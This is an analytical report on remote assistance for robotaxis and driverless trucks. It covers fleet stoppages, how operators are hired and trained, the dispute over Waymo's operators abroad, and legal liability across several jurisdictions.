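Lu Guanggu, a passenger, told Wang that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the reason as a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, lasted nearly two hours.

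Police attributed the event to a "suspected system failure" but did not explain what caused it. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the vehicles had probably lost communication with Baidu's central systems and that their driving software had not failed. This explanation fits the recorded message and the number of cars that stopped together, but it is an outside expert's inference. Apollo Go's customer service said operations had resumed but declined to give details, and Baidu had made no public statement when Wang's article appeared. Without an established cause, outsiders cannot judge whether any repair would prevent another stop.

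If Zhu is right, more remote operators would not have kept the cars moving. Under China's limit of three vehicles per officer, at least 34 officers would have been responsible for 100 stopped cars, but an officer cannot help a car that is out of contact. More customer service staff could have answered Lu's calls, and more field crews could have reached the cars sooner.

The cars' behavior without a connection mattered most. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in traffic lanes. If vehicles can do this, the length of the operators' queue matters much less.

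### Empty batteries on 4 July

San Francisco had another large stoppage on 4 July 2026, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) blamed heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. Gazetteer SF described lines of Waymo cars in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, with some stuck in a roundabout. Tow trucks had to remove the cars that had lost power. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Malfunction During San Francisco July 4th* (2026) recorded no injuries.

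Remote operators can do little for a car with an empty battery, however many are on duty. A dispatcher can help earlier by keeping cars with a low charge away from a large event or calling them back before the roads fill up. Once a car runs out of charge, the company depends on tow trucks, which get stuck in the same traffic. If 12 cars need towing and three trucks each take an hour per trip, the last car leaves the road after four hours.

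## Hiring, training and checking contracted operators

A vehicle maker or its vendor has to hire remote operators who can judge an unfamiliar street, train them for the requests they will receive and check their work for mistakes. Most of the published detail comes from the companies' letters to Markey and describes their own employees, although Waymo also uses vendors. A contract could hold a vendor's staff to the same requirements.

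The table compares what the seven companies told Markey, with one detail about Motional's licences from Markey's office.

| Company | Main hiring requirements | Training | Hours and breaks | How it checks work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, five years of driving, clean record | Coursework, shadowing, hands-on practice | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week | Performance metrics, recorded sessions |
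| May Mobility | US licence, experience of remote operations | Multi-day boot camp, simulations, supervised live work | 10-minute break per 75 minutes worked, plus lunch | Session database, live observation |
| Motional | US licence, with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days | Not stated | Completed sessions, time taken |
| Nuro | US licence, clean record | "Structured qualification programs" | Not stated | Continuing monitoring |
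| Tesla | US licence for at least three years, clean record | Classroom, behind the wheel, simulated cases | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Random audits of requests |
| Waymo | Licence, five years with a clean record; B2 English in the Philippines | Lectures, shadowing, simulations, supervised live work | Nine-hour shifts, extra breaks when tired | Correctness, handling time, sampled events |
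| Zoox | Licence, computer and communication skills | Follows California's rules and SAE's recommendations | Regular breaks and lunch | Tests, audits, live supervision |

### Selection

A driving licence shows that an applicant once passed a test of road rules. It also gives the company a record to check, which is Aurora's stated reason for requiring a licence. Motional exempts a few operators who cannot get one because of a physical disability. This is sensible, since someone who cannot press a pedal may still be good at judging what is happening at a junction.

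Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. These tests are closer to the work, because an agent may have to tell which lamp is lit or whether a car will fit through a gap. In the Philippines, Waymo requires English at level B2, the fourth of six levels on the European scale and roughly upper-intermediate. That is probably enough to respond to a structured prompt from a car. Talking to a police officer after a collision is harder, and Waymo leaves that to its Event Response Team in the United States.

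Companies disagree about which background is most useful. May Mobility strongly prefers people with experience of driverless vehicles and a related degree. Tesla looks for people who have driven for ride-hailing services and know the local traffic laws. Aurora has retrained some of its own commercially licensed drivers. None of the letters compares how well these groups perform.

### Training and certification

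Training usually moves from the classroom to simulations and then to live vehicles under supervision. Waymo's trainees work through recordings of real events. May Mobility's trainees must pass an assessment before they help live vehicles, first away from public roads and later on public roads. A Tesla team lead evaluates each trainee after the initial training and again after a round of simulated cases.

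Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, so a new agent can start with simple checks, such as whether a car is clean, while learning to suggest paths. None of the other six companies described a similar system.

In China, *Competency Requirements* sets one general exam for remote safety officers. They must also have a licence and three years of driving experience, and pass a practical test on the remote platform. The exam has 100 questions, which officers usually have 40 minutes to answer, and the pass mark is 90. Forty questions cover emergencies and ten cover traffic law. An officer could therefore get every traffic law question wrong and still pass, which a minimum score for each subject would prevent.

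A company can learn little about rare mistakes from even a well-designed test. An agent who gets 2% of scenes wrong has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of answering all the scenes in a 50-scene test correctly. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 answers, a company would need about 30,000 answers without a mistake. At 20 requests an hour, that would take 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of full-time work.

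Certification can screen out people who are clearly unsuited to the job. To find out how often those who pass make mistakes, the company has to keep checking their work and combine the results from many operators.

### Shifts and fitness for duty

Aurora's specialists alternate between three and four 12-hour shifts a week, which averages 42 hours including breaks. May Mobility's agents have shifts of eight and a quarter hours and spend just under seven of those hours on active work. Tesla's operators get two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch, though they can take more breaks with a team lead's approval. If the standard breaks are evenly spaced, Tesla's operators work for nearly two hours at a stretch, compared with 75 minutes at May Mobility.

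Long shifts mean fewer handovers and more days off, but operators' judgement is less reliable in the last hours of a 12-hour night shift. How much less reliable depends partly on how busy they are, which Aurora does not disclose. Any company could compare its operators' mistakes early and late in a shift and set the hours accordingly.

Commercial services have little outside guidance. BSI's guide to human factors in remote operation, BSI Flex 1887, currently covers only development testing and advanced trials.

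Waymo's typical shifts overlap by an hour, which leaves time for a handover. Its agents can log out when tired, and the software then stops sending them requests. But if a vendor deducts pay for that time or counts it against a target, tired agents have a reason to keep working.

Discipline can have the same effect. May Mobility removes tired agents from duty without disciplining them, and Aurora bans retaliation against people who report fatigue. Tesla lets operators stop working if they report fatigue, but may fire those found drowsy. Tesla's rule encourages operators to report fatigue early if they trust that a report will not count against them, and to hide it if they don't.

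Besides testing its agents' skills, Waymo randomly selects 45% of them every three months for a drug and alcohol test. If each selection is independent, an agent has about a 9% chance (0.55^4) of going a year without a random test. The tests may deter agents from drinking before work, but they will miss most of those who arrive drunk on a particular day. May Mobility asks its agents before every shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them.

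The draft standard from the China Academy of Transportation Sciences goes further and calls for an alcohol test and other health checks before each shift, as well as checks of the equipment and vehicles. An officer who becomes unwell mid-shift asks for a replacement. At the end of the shift, the officer repeats the equipment and vehicle checks and records any problems.

The academy planned to have a final version of the standard ready in May 2025, but the China Communications and Transportation Association, which would issue it, does not appear to have published one. Under the association's rules, its standards are voluntary and may not set professional qualifications, so companies could use a published version as a manual, but it would not license operators. In its notes, the academy describes a national training and assessment system as a later goal.

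*Competency Requirements*, by contrast, did take effect, on 5 September 2025. A different body, the China Road Traffic Safety Association, issued it to replace a 2023 version. It is also a voluntary association standard, though the Ministry of Public Security's road safety research centre and Wuhan's traffic police helped to draft it. It covers what officers must know and be able to do, but does not set out a routine of checks for each shift, as the draft does.

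### Quality checks and removal from duty

Reviewing a random sample of answers finds few mistakes when mistakes are rare. In the earlier example, 70 agents gave 33,600 answers a day, three or four of them wrong. A reviewer who checked a random 1% of those answers would read 336 a day and find about one mistake a month. It makes more sense to review every answer that could put someone in danger, such as one that lets a car pass a school bus, and to sample the rest.

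Waymo retrains and recertifies all its agents every six months, and team leads coach them monthly. Retraining is most useful when it covers what has changed since the last session, including new software, new cities and recent mistakes. Agents who have answered thousands of routine questions also need practice with rare ones.

When an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification and requires remedial training. Tesla takes operators off live work for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility counsels the agent individually and dismisses anyone whose mistakes persist or are serious enough. Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures.

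Aurora's approach deals with causes that retraining cannot fix. If a badly worded question led to a wrong answer, other agents will still face the same question after the one who answered it is retrained. Waymo's rule removes a possible danger quickly, but it gives agents a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes, especially if decertification means lost pay. A company could still take agents off the type of request they got wrong, while guaranteeing that they won't lose pay for mistakes they report themselves.

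Scoring operators on handling time can also favor the less accurate ones when reviewers check too few answers to catch rare mistakes. Suppose one operator takes 20 seconds per answer and makes two mistakes in 10,000 answers, while another takes 30 seconds and makes one. If a team lead reviews 50 answers a month from each, the chance of finding any mistake is about 1% for the faster operator and 0.5% for the slower one. In most months both get perfect marks for correctness, so the faster operator looks better despite being twice as likely to be wrong.

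A company that measures handling time therefore also needs a way to detect rushed answers before they cause harm. Testing agents on recorded scenes with known answers would do this if the scenes included enough rare and dangerous cases. The company can also give the same score for speed to every answer that arrives within a reasonable time, so that agents gain nothing by rushing. It can count a justified "cannot tell" or an escalation as a correct answer. Handling time would still help managers plan staffing and find requests that confuse people.

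### What TÜV SÜD audited

Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether these checks work. Waymo's main evidence is a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, which Waymo (2025) summarised in *Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs*. The auditors reviewed training and how Waymo carried out its procedures, considered cybersecurity, and spent several days watching operations at a remote assistance site.

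The audit is better evidence than Waymo's description alone because outsiders saw the work. It shows that Waymo followed a process, but not how often its agents were right. The summary does not include error rates, the number of sessions the auditors reviewed or any weaknesses they found. Waymo did not say which of its four sites the auditors visited, so it is unclear whether they watched any of the vendors' staff in the Philippines.

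Waymo says its programme met the audit's benchmark, the AVSC's best practice. AutoVision News explained that this best practice treats remote assistance as not critical to safety. A programme could follow it without showing what happens when an agent wrongly tells a car that a bus's signals are off. An agent made that mistake in Austin about two months after Waymo announced the audit. One error does not discredit the auditors, since even a well-run programme will make some, but a future audit should measure wrong answers and what the cars did in response.

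### The dispute over overseas contractors

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that has remote operators abroad. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because road rules differ between countries. Rules also differ between US states, and an agent licensed in Michigan may have to respond to a request from a car in Texas. Waymo says it trains its Philippine agents on local road rules, but it does not describe in its letter what they must know to pass. A test on the rules of every city an agent serves would address Markey's concern better than a US licence, and agents in both countries should have to take it.

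The office's argument about distance is weak for this kind of work because the extra latency is about a tenth of a second and the car keeps driving itself. Its objection about foreign law is stronger. A centre in the Philippines may be subject to different rules on cybersecurity and data protection, and US investigators could find it harder to inspect the centre or question its staff. But having the staff in the United States does not guarantee cooperation. After Cruise's 2023 collision, the company's own lawyers could not question either of the Arizona operators.

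Waymo's agents cannot drive the cars, and only US staff may use the tool that prompts a car to move onto the shoulder. Markey therefore overstates the risk when he warns that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, 2026). Intruders could still send wrong answers to cars that requested help. Waymo's defences include restricted entry, company-managed devices and hardware keys for logging in. The company can also move work to another site, which would limit the damage once someone noticed the intrusion.

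At the Senate hearing in February, Markey also objected to offshoring jobs, NDTV reported. That concern is a reasonable subject for employment policy, but it isn't directly relevant to whether the agents give correct answers.

Waymo answers the safety concerns by pointing to its training, its supervision and its practice of keeping the most complex tasks in the United States. Keeping those tasks in the country protects against a poor response to a collision, but it helps less with ordinary requests, because a simple yes or no can also be dangerous. Waymo did not tell Markey whether agents in the Philippines answer questions about school buses.

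Some companies have made domestic staffing a selling point. In August 2026 the Houston trucking company Bot Auto promised to keep its remote assistants only in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. The assistants talk to police and emergency crews, switch on hazard lights and can help shut down a truck when an officer asks. Bot Auto said that domestic staff would avoid delay and miscommunication. Omar Villarreal, a major in the Texas Department of Public Safety, agreed that poor communication could waste valuable time in an emergency.

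Their argument is most persuasive for calls with people at the scene, which Waymo also assigns to its US team. It does not show that someone in Manila is worse at telling which lane a row of cones has closed. Bot Auto also had a commercial reason to make the promise, which came months after Markey's findings and seven weeks after NHTSA warned developers about driverless vehicles obstructing emergency crews.

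Neither side has published error rates by country or employer. Waymo could check fairly easily whether they differ, because its software already assigns each request to any available agent with the right certificate. It could compare answers to the same type of request at the same time of day.

The comparison would need a lot of data. Suppose agents in one country make one mistake in 10,000 answers and those in the other make two. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, Waymo would have to review about 235,000 answers from each country. With 35 agents on duty in each country and 20 requests an hour per agent, they would give that many answers in two weeks. If Waymo reviewed only 1% of answers, the comparison would take nearly four years.

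Even then, a difference between the countries could come from either location or employer, because Waymo's Philippine agents work through vendors. To separate the two, Waymo would need to compare employees with contractors in the same country, or give all of them the same recorded scenes and look at how each vendor trains and pays its staff.

### Pay and working conditions

None of the seven letters states a wage. Aurora's comes closest, saying that its specialists are employees who can receive an annual bonus, company shares and benefits. Waymo declined an interview with the columnist Anthony Maddela about its Philippine agents, according to Premium Buzz News' *When Waymo Stalls Who You Gonna Call?* (2026). Waymo's letter to Markey describes a wellness programme that assesses agents' mental health and cognitive overload, but does not state their pay or target handling time.

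More is known about the people who look after the cars in person. Fortune (2026) reported that workers using Honk, an app for towing jobs, had earned as much as $24 for closing a Waymo car's door and up to $80 for towing one. They could spend up to an hour looking for the car, so a worker might earn $24 for an hour's work, before fuel. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a depot worker about cleaning Waymo's cars, including removing human faeces from the back seat. These jobs are too different from remote assistance to indicate what the agents in the Philippines earn or how hard they work.

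Working conditions affect safety as well as the workers themselves. If low pay or harsh targets lead agents to leave after a few months, beginners will answer more of the vehicles' requests, even if the training is good. A maker can require its vendors to report staff turnover, overtime, missed breaks and individual targets, and compare these with the mistakes its reviewers find.

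## Who is responsible in law

A vehicle maker and the vendor it hires to provide remote operators both need to know who is legally responsible if a stopped vehicle blocks a road, or restarts on bad advice and hurts someone. More than one party may be responsible, because a regulator, an injured person and a prosecutor can each pursue a different company or person over the same event.

### Four kinds of responsibility

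| Kind | Who pursues it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to the regulator | The authority that issues permits, or a city | Restrictions, penalties or loss of the permit |
| Civil liability | The injured person or an insurer | Compensation |
| Criminal liability | A prosecutor | A fine or prison |
| Indemnity | One company against another | Repayment under their contract |

Cruise's 2023 collision shows that a company can be penalized for reasons that have little to do with who owes the injured person compensation. Cruise lost its California permit after claims that it had paused a video of the crash before the part that showed the pedestrian being dragged, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In a separate federal criminal case in 2024, Cruise admitted filing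 a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Both outcomes depended heavily on what the company told officials.

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. It does not bind the injured person, and it cannot restore a lost permit or spare anyone a prison sentence. Suppose a court orders a maker to pay $2 million for a mistake by a vendor's operator. If the vendor has promised to cover such losses but has only $500,000 in insurance and assets, the maker bears the other $1.5 million. A maker should check a vendor's insurance as carefully as the wording of the contract.

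To convict an individual, a prosecutor normally has to show that the person was at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. That driver sat in the car and was supposed to watch the road. A remote assistant who answers one question about a sign would probably be harder to convict, especially where the law treats the automated driving system (ADS) as the driver.

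### Who must watch and who must respond

The table compares the main duties in five places. Great Britain's scheme is not yet fully in force, and some of California's duties begin in July 2028.

| Place | Who must watch | Who must respond to a stop | How fast | Can a contractor do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Technical supervisor, through the vehicle's signals | Technical supervisor | Without delay | Yes, but the keeper must ensure that it gets done |
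| Great Britain | Licensed operator | Licensed operator | Depends on regulations and licence terms | Depends on the same terms, with the licence holder still answerable |
| Japan | Supervisor, on board or in a control room | Supervisor, plus a field crew after a crash | Immediately | The permit holder must appoint the supervisor and keeps its own duties |
| California | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials, and immediate dispatch of a field crew from 2028 | Yes, with limits on who may supply field crews |
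| China | Remote safety officer, for up to three vehicles | Remote safety officer | No fixed time in the national guidance | The transport company keeps the main duty for safe operation |

### Germany, Britain and Japan

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The Act gives separate duties to the manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervisor. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, which would often be the ground-operations company. The technical supervisor is a person who can switch off the ADS and approve manoeuvres remotely.

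The supervisor does not have to watch each vehicle constantly. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must reach a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send enough data for the supervisor to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. Once the vehicle is in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact anyone inside and take any steps needed for road safety.

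German law also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and not to carry it out if it would endanger people. American companies describe the same check as a feature of their designs. Because the check is a legal requirement in Germany, an injured person there has a stronger argument that a vehicle that followed dangerous advice was defective.

The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risk of cyberattack, provide a secure radio link and offer training. An injured person can claim from the keeper without proving fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one event and €2 million for property damage. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor, who can still be prosecuted for negligently injuring someone.

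The manufacturer may also owe compensation for a defect. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the company that developed the automated driving system, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board could take over as the "user in charge", a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. One company can hold both roles.

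This division fits a maker that supplies vehicles to a ground company, but when an operator's staff give bad advice and the entity's software acts on it, responsibility does not clearly belong to either role. The regulator can require either or both companies to put things right or pay a penalty. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with a more serious offence if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be guilty as well.

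Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and may then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The injured person can therefore claim compensation without finding out whether the operator or the software made the mistake.

In 2025 the British government set the second half of 2027 as its target for the full scheme, with passenger pilots from spring 2026. A contractor cannot know exactly how much of a licensed operator's work it may take on until the detailed regulations are in force.

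Japan has the strictest duty to monitor driverless vehicles. Its amended Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, requires a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission for "specified automated operation", or driving with no human driver under set conditions. The permit holder must appoint a supervisor, who works either in the vehicle or in a control room with video and sound. The supervisor has to monitor whether the automated driving system is working and end the operation immediately if it isn't.

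After a crash, a remote supervisor must immediately alert the fire service and send someone to the scene, and must also report to the police. The permit holder therefore needs a field crew as well as a control room. The company that operates the vehicle for its own benefit generally has to pay for injuries unless it can prove that it took due care, that someone else was at fault and that the vehicle had no defect. Germany has a similar rule for the vehicle's keeper.

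### California

California gives nearly all the duties to the manufacturer, here meaning the company responsible for the automated vehicle. Since July 2026, a manufacturer has had to "continuously monitor the status" of every driverless vehicle it has on a public road. A remote operator must answer the manufacturer's emergency line within 30 seconds and know where its vehicles are and what they are doing. The operator must also be able to immobilise a vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

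The wording does not rule out continuous monitoring by software, since it requires a human only to answer the call. Waymo's practice of having agents respond to requests instead of watching cars therefore seems compatible with it. Emergency officials can also order vehicles to leave or avoid an area, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. Heavy trucks are exempt from the rules on in-vehicle voice links and override access, but not from the telephone rule.

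Another bill, SB 1246, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires manufacturers to have enough staff for remote operators to respond immediately to every request, except during wider network failures outside the manufacturer's control. Manufacturers must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they plan for. A manufacturer that underestimates this number could meet the capacity rule but still breach the staffing rule.

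The manufacturer must immediately send a "local incident technician" when a vehicle obstructs traffic and needs help on site, or when an emergency official requests one. If a shared failure stops many vehicles, the manufacturer must immediately tell the affected cities where the vehicles are. The technicians may work for a contractor, but only one that employs at least 50 technicians or uses a towing firm that has an agreement with the police or another public agency. This appears to rule out sending whichever independent worker accepts a job on an app.

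Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) described a draft that required one remote operator for every five passenger vehicles and required remote assistants to hold a California driving licence. The committee doubted that the state could require the licence, because only California residents can apply for one. It also argued that assistants do not perform the driving task, and warned that federal law might override some of the bill's vehicle-design rules.

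The committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell that put the best number of vehicles per supervisor at five to seven. With only three, supervisors tended to mistake normal driving for a problem. These findings conflict with China's limit of three and with Feng's doubts about monitoring even four. The law's final version sets no ratio, which is reasonable given this disagreement.

The legislature wrote in its findings that anyone giving vehicles "remote input" must be in the United States, but the rule it enacted covers only remote drivers, who must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Waymo's agents in the Philippines give advice and do not drive, so they could continue under this rule.

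A city or county can seek penalties from a company that breaches SB 1246's new chapter on incident response, but a breach is not a crime. The penalty is up to $5,000 each time the company fails to send a technician or give notice of a fleetwide failure, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. A court must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was a repeat, and may consider causes beyond the company's control.

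These sums are small for a large company. Waymo retrieved 62 cars after the San Francisco power cut, and even if every one had incurred the $10,000 maximum, the total would have been $620,000. Action against a company's permit is a stronger threat. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, the California DMV can reduce the size of a fleet, limit the hours, roads or weather conditions in which it operates, or require a person in the vehicle. Before then, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the permit.

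Police officers can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer reports a danger of injury. The notice addresses the problem of having no driver to ticket, but it is not a fine.

The DMV's reports on immobilised vehicles count a stop only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away, in person or remotely. A 20-minute stop in a traffic lane is left out if an operator's advice gets the vehicle moving again. Most of Waymo's long stops during the power cut would also have been left out, because the car eventually drove on by itself. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the Public Utilities Commission's separate rules for robotaxi services still apply. The Commission's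 stoppage reports can cover some of these cases.

### China after the Wuhan stop

China's three-vehicle limit is only guidance, so much depends on local rules. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, for example, require the owner or manager of a fully driverless vehicle to pay when the vehicle is at fault. The owner or manager can then recover the money from the maker if a defect caused the crash. A taxi company that owns the cars would therefore face the first claim, even if its partner had written the software.

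A few weeks after Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan in March 2026, the central government suspended new permits nationwide. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that companies could not add vehicles, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension affected companies that had no part in the Wuhan failure. The response was blunt, but defensible if officials feared that other fleets had the same weakness.

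*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that authorisations for robotaxis in China were in force again. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) described a gradual return and reported that the driving-software company Momenta then received a test licence in Shenzhen.

China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reported that in October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou. A Volkswagen joint venture won a test licence in Hefei at about the same time. Xpeng's licence is stronger evidence that driverless services can expand again, because Volkswagen's is for Level 3 automation, which relies on a human driver to take over.

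Baidu's service also returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan by early August, according to ifeng's *Baidu's Apollo Go Reportedly Resumes Service in Wuhan* (2026, in Chinese). City transport officials had promised in April to publish the findings of their investigation and the company's corrections. As of September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *Apollo Go Returns to Parts of Wuhan* (2026, in Chinese), though regulators may know more than the public does.

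### No federal standard in the United States

The United States has no federal safety standard for remote assistance. As of Gioino's May 2026 review, it also had no federal law devoted to automated vehicle safety. States set most of the rules for operating these vehicles, while NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls.

Senator Edward Markey began an investigation on 3 February 2026 by sending 14 questions to each of the seven companies. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed under questioning from Markey that the company had remote operators overseas. Markey published his report on 31 March, urged NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill that would set standards for operators' location and qualifications, latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

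Markey does not appear to have introduced that bill by early December. His AV Safety Data Act, which he introduced on 29 January, before the investigation began, is a separate bill. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey explained at the time that the act would make companies report unplanned stoppages, miles travelled and certain injuries. This would help regulators compare fleets, but the act would not set qualifications for remote operators.

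Other members of Congress have proposed parts of a federal framework. In May the House transport committee included rules for driverless trucks in a five-year transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. The bill would require remote assistants for those trucks to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). This requirement goes further than California's law, which restricts the location only of remote drivers. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed national standards to keep automated vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

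Neither proposal would settle who pays when an operator gives a bad answer. For now, that depends mostly on state law, so a company that serves several states from one control room may face different rules in each.

### Should the maker or the operator answer for bad advice?

Koopman proposes that the manufacturer should be legally responsible for negligent driving whenever its automated driving system (ADS) is engaged. If the ADS accepted bad advice, it would be at fault for accepting it. The manufacturer would be the main responsible party unless a remote driver fully controlled the vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals. Contracts with vendors would not release the manufacturer from this responsibility.

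The strongest argument for this is that the manufacturer controls most of what makes bad advice dangerous. It designs the question, chooses what the operator sees and decides how much weight the ADS gives the reply. In the Austin school-bus case, Waymo could have worded the question differently or required a second answer, while a vendor's employee could not have done either.

One objection to Koopman's rule is that the manufacturer would sometimes pay for a mistake that even a careful design might not catch, because the ADS often cannot check an operator's answer about something it could not interpret itself. The rule could still be a fair way to allocate costs, since the manufacturer profits from the service and can insure it, but it would fit less well as a finding that the software was negligent.

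The rule might also keep vehicles stopped for too long. A manufacturer that pays for every harmful restart, but little for a blocked lane, has reason to leave vehicles standing. Penalties for obstruction, such as California's, partly offset this incentive. If a ground company employs the operators, the manufacturer would also pay for harm caused by training and shifts it does not control, unless it had negotiated an indemnity or the right to inspect them.

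The alternative is to hold remote assistants responsible for negligent decisions, even when the company calls those decisions advice. One reason is that a person can cause a crash without touching a steering wheel. Liability also discourages conduct that no software designer can fully prevent, such as working drunk or approving requests without looking at them.

Koopman strongly recommends against making assistants the main responsible party. He fears that they would become a "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Other people's decisions may leave an assistant with a poor view, a badly worded question and a target for answering quickly. Assistants also rarely have enough money to compensate a seriously injured person. If they could be prosecuted for any answer, they would have reason to reply "cannot tell" too often, which would leave more vehicles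 stopped in the road.

He would not exempt remote operators entirely, though. They could still be held legally responsible for negligent or reckless behaviour, and states would require a suitable licence, training records and a log of who handled each session. He also suggests that operators work in a specified jurisdiction, such as the state where the vehicles drive. The log matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether the cause was a careless operator or a bad question.

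Koopman warns that in some states nobody might be responsible if an overseas assistant's bad advice led to a death. This is plausible for criminal liability but probably overstates the gap in civil law. An injured person could still try to sue the vendor for its employee's negligence, or the manufacturer for a defective design. The main difficulty is the time and expense of proving either claim when the companies hold the recordings. A rule naming one company to pay first would remove much of that burden.

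### One collision under two laws

Suppose a maker supplies a robotaxi to a ground company, which owns and runs it and hires a vendor for remote assistance. The car stops at roadworks, where a worker is holding up a stop sign. The vendor's operator misreads the sign and tells the car to proceed. It hits a cyclist and stops in the lane. The police ask for it to be moved, but a field crew takes 50 minutes to arrive, and an ambulance is stuck behind the car the whole time.

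The table applies German law and California's rules as they will stand from July 2028. It leaves out facts that a court would consider, such as whether the cyclist was partly at fault.

| Question | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can the cyclist pursue first? | The ground company, as keeper, and its insurer | The maker, the ground company or the vendor |
| What must the cyclist prove? | That the car's operation caused the injury | Usually negligence or a defect, and which company was responsible |
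| Could the operator face prosecution? | Yes, for negligent injury | Less likely, because the operator was not driving |
| Who answers for the blocked ambulance? | The technical supervisor, who must act without delay, and the keeper, who must ensure that this happens | The maker, with a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| What can the regulator do? | Restrict or withdraw the approvals that the car needs | Restrict or suspend the maker's permit |

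In Germany the ground company's insurer pays the cyclist first, so the cyclist does not need to know whether the operator or the software was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker, for example by arguing that the car should have rejected the operator's instruction. The maker might reply that the car's path looked clear and that only the sign, which the operator had misread, required it to wait.

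In California the cyclist may have to sue several companies and obtain their records to learn what the operator saw. The city's case is simpler because it needs only the time of the police request and the time the obstruction ended. If the maker sent the crew at once but traffic delayed them, the separate $5,000 penalty for failing to send a technician would not apply. The maker could still owe the $10,000, although a court may take the traffic into account.

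A ground company that expands from California to Germany would therefore need different indemnities in its contract with the maker. In Germany, the ground company is likely to pay the cyclist first, so it needs an indemnity from the maker for software faults. In California, the city penalizes the maker, so the maker needs an indemnity from the ground company for slow field crews.
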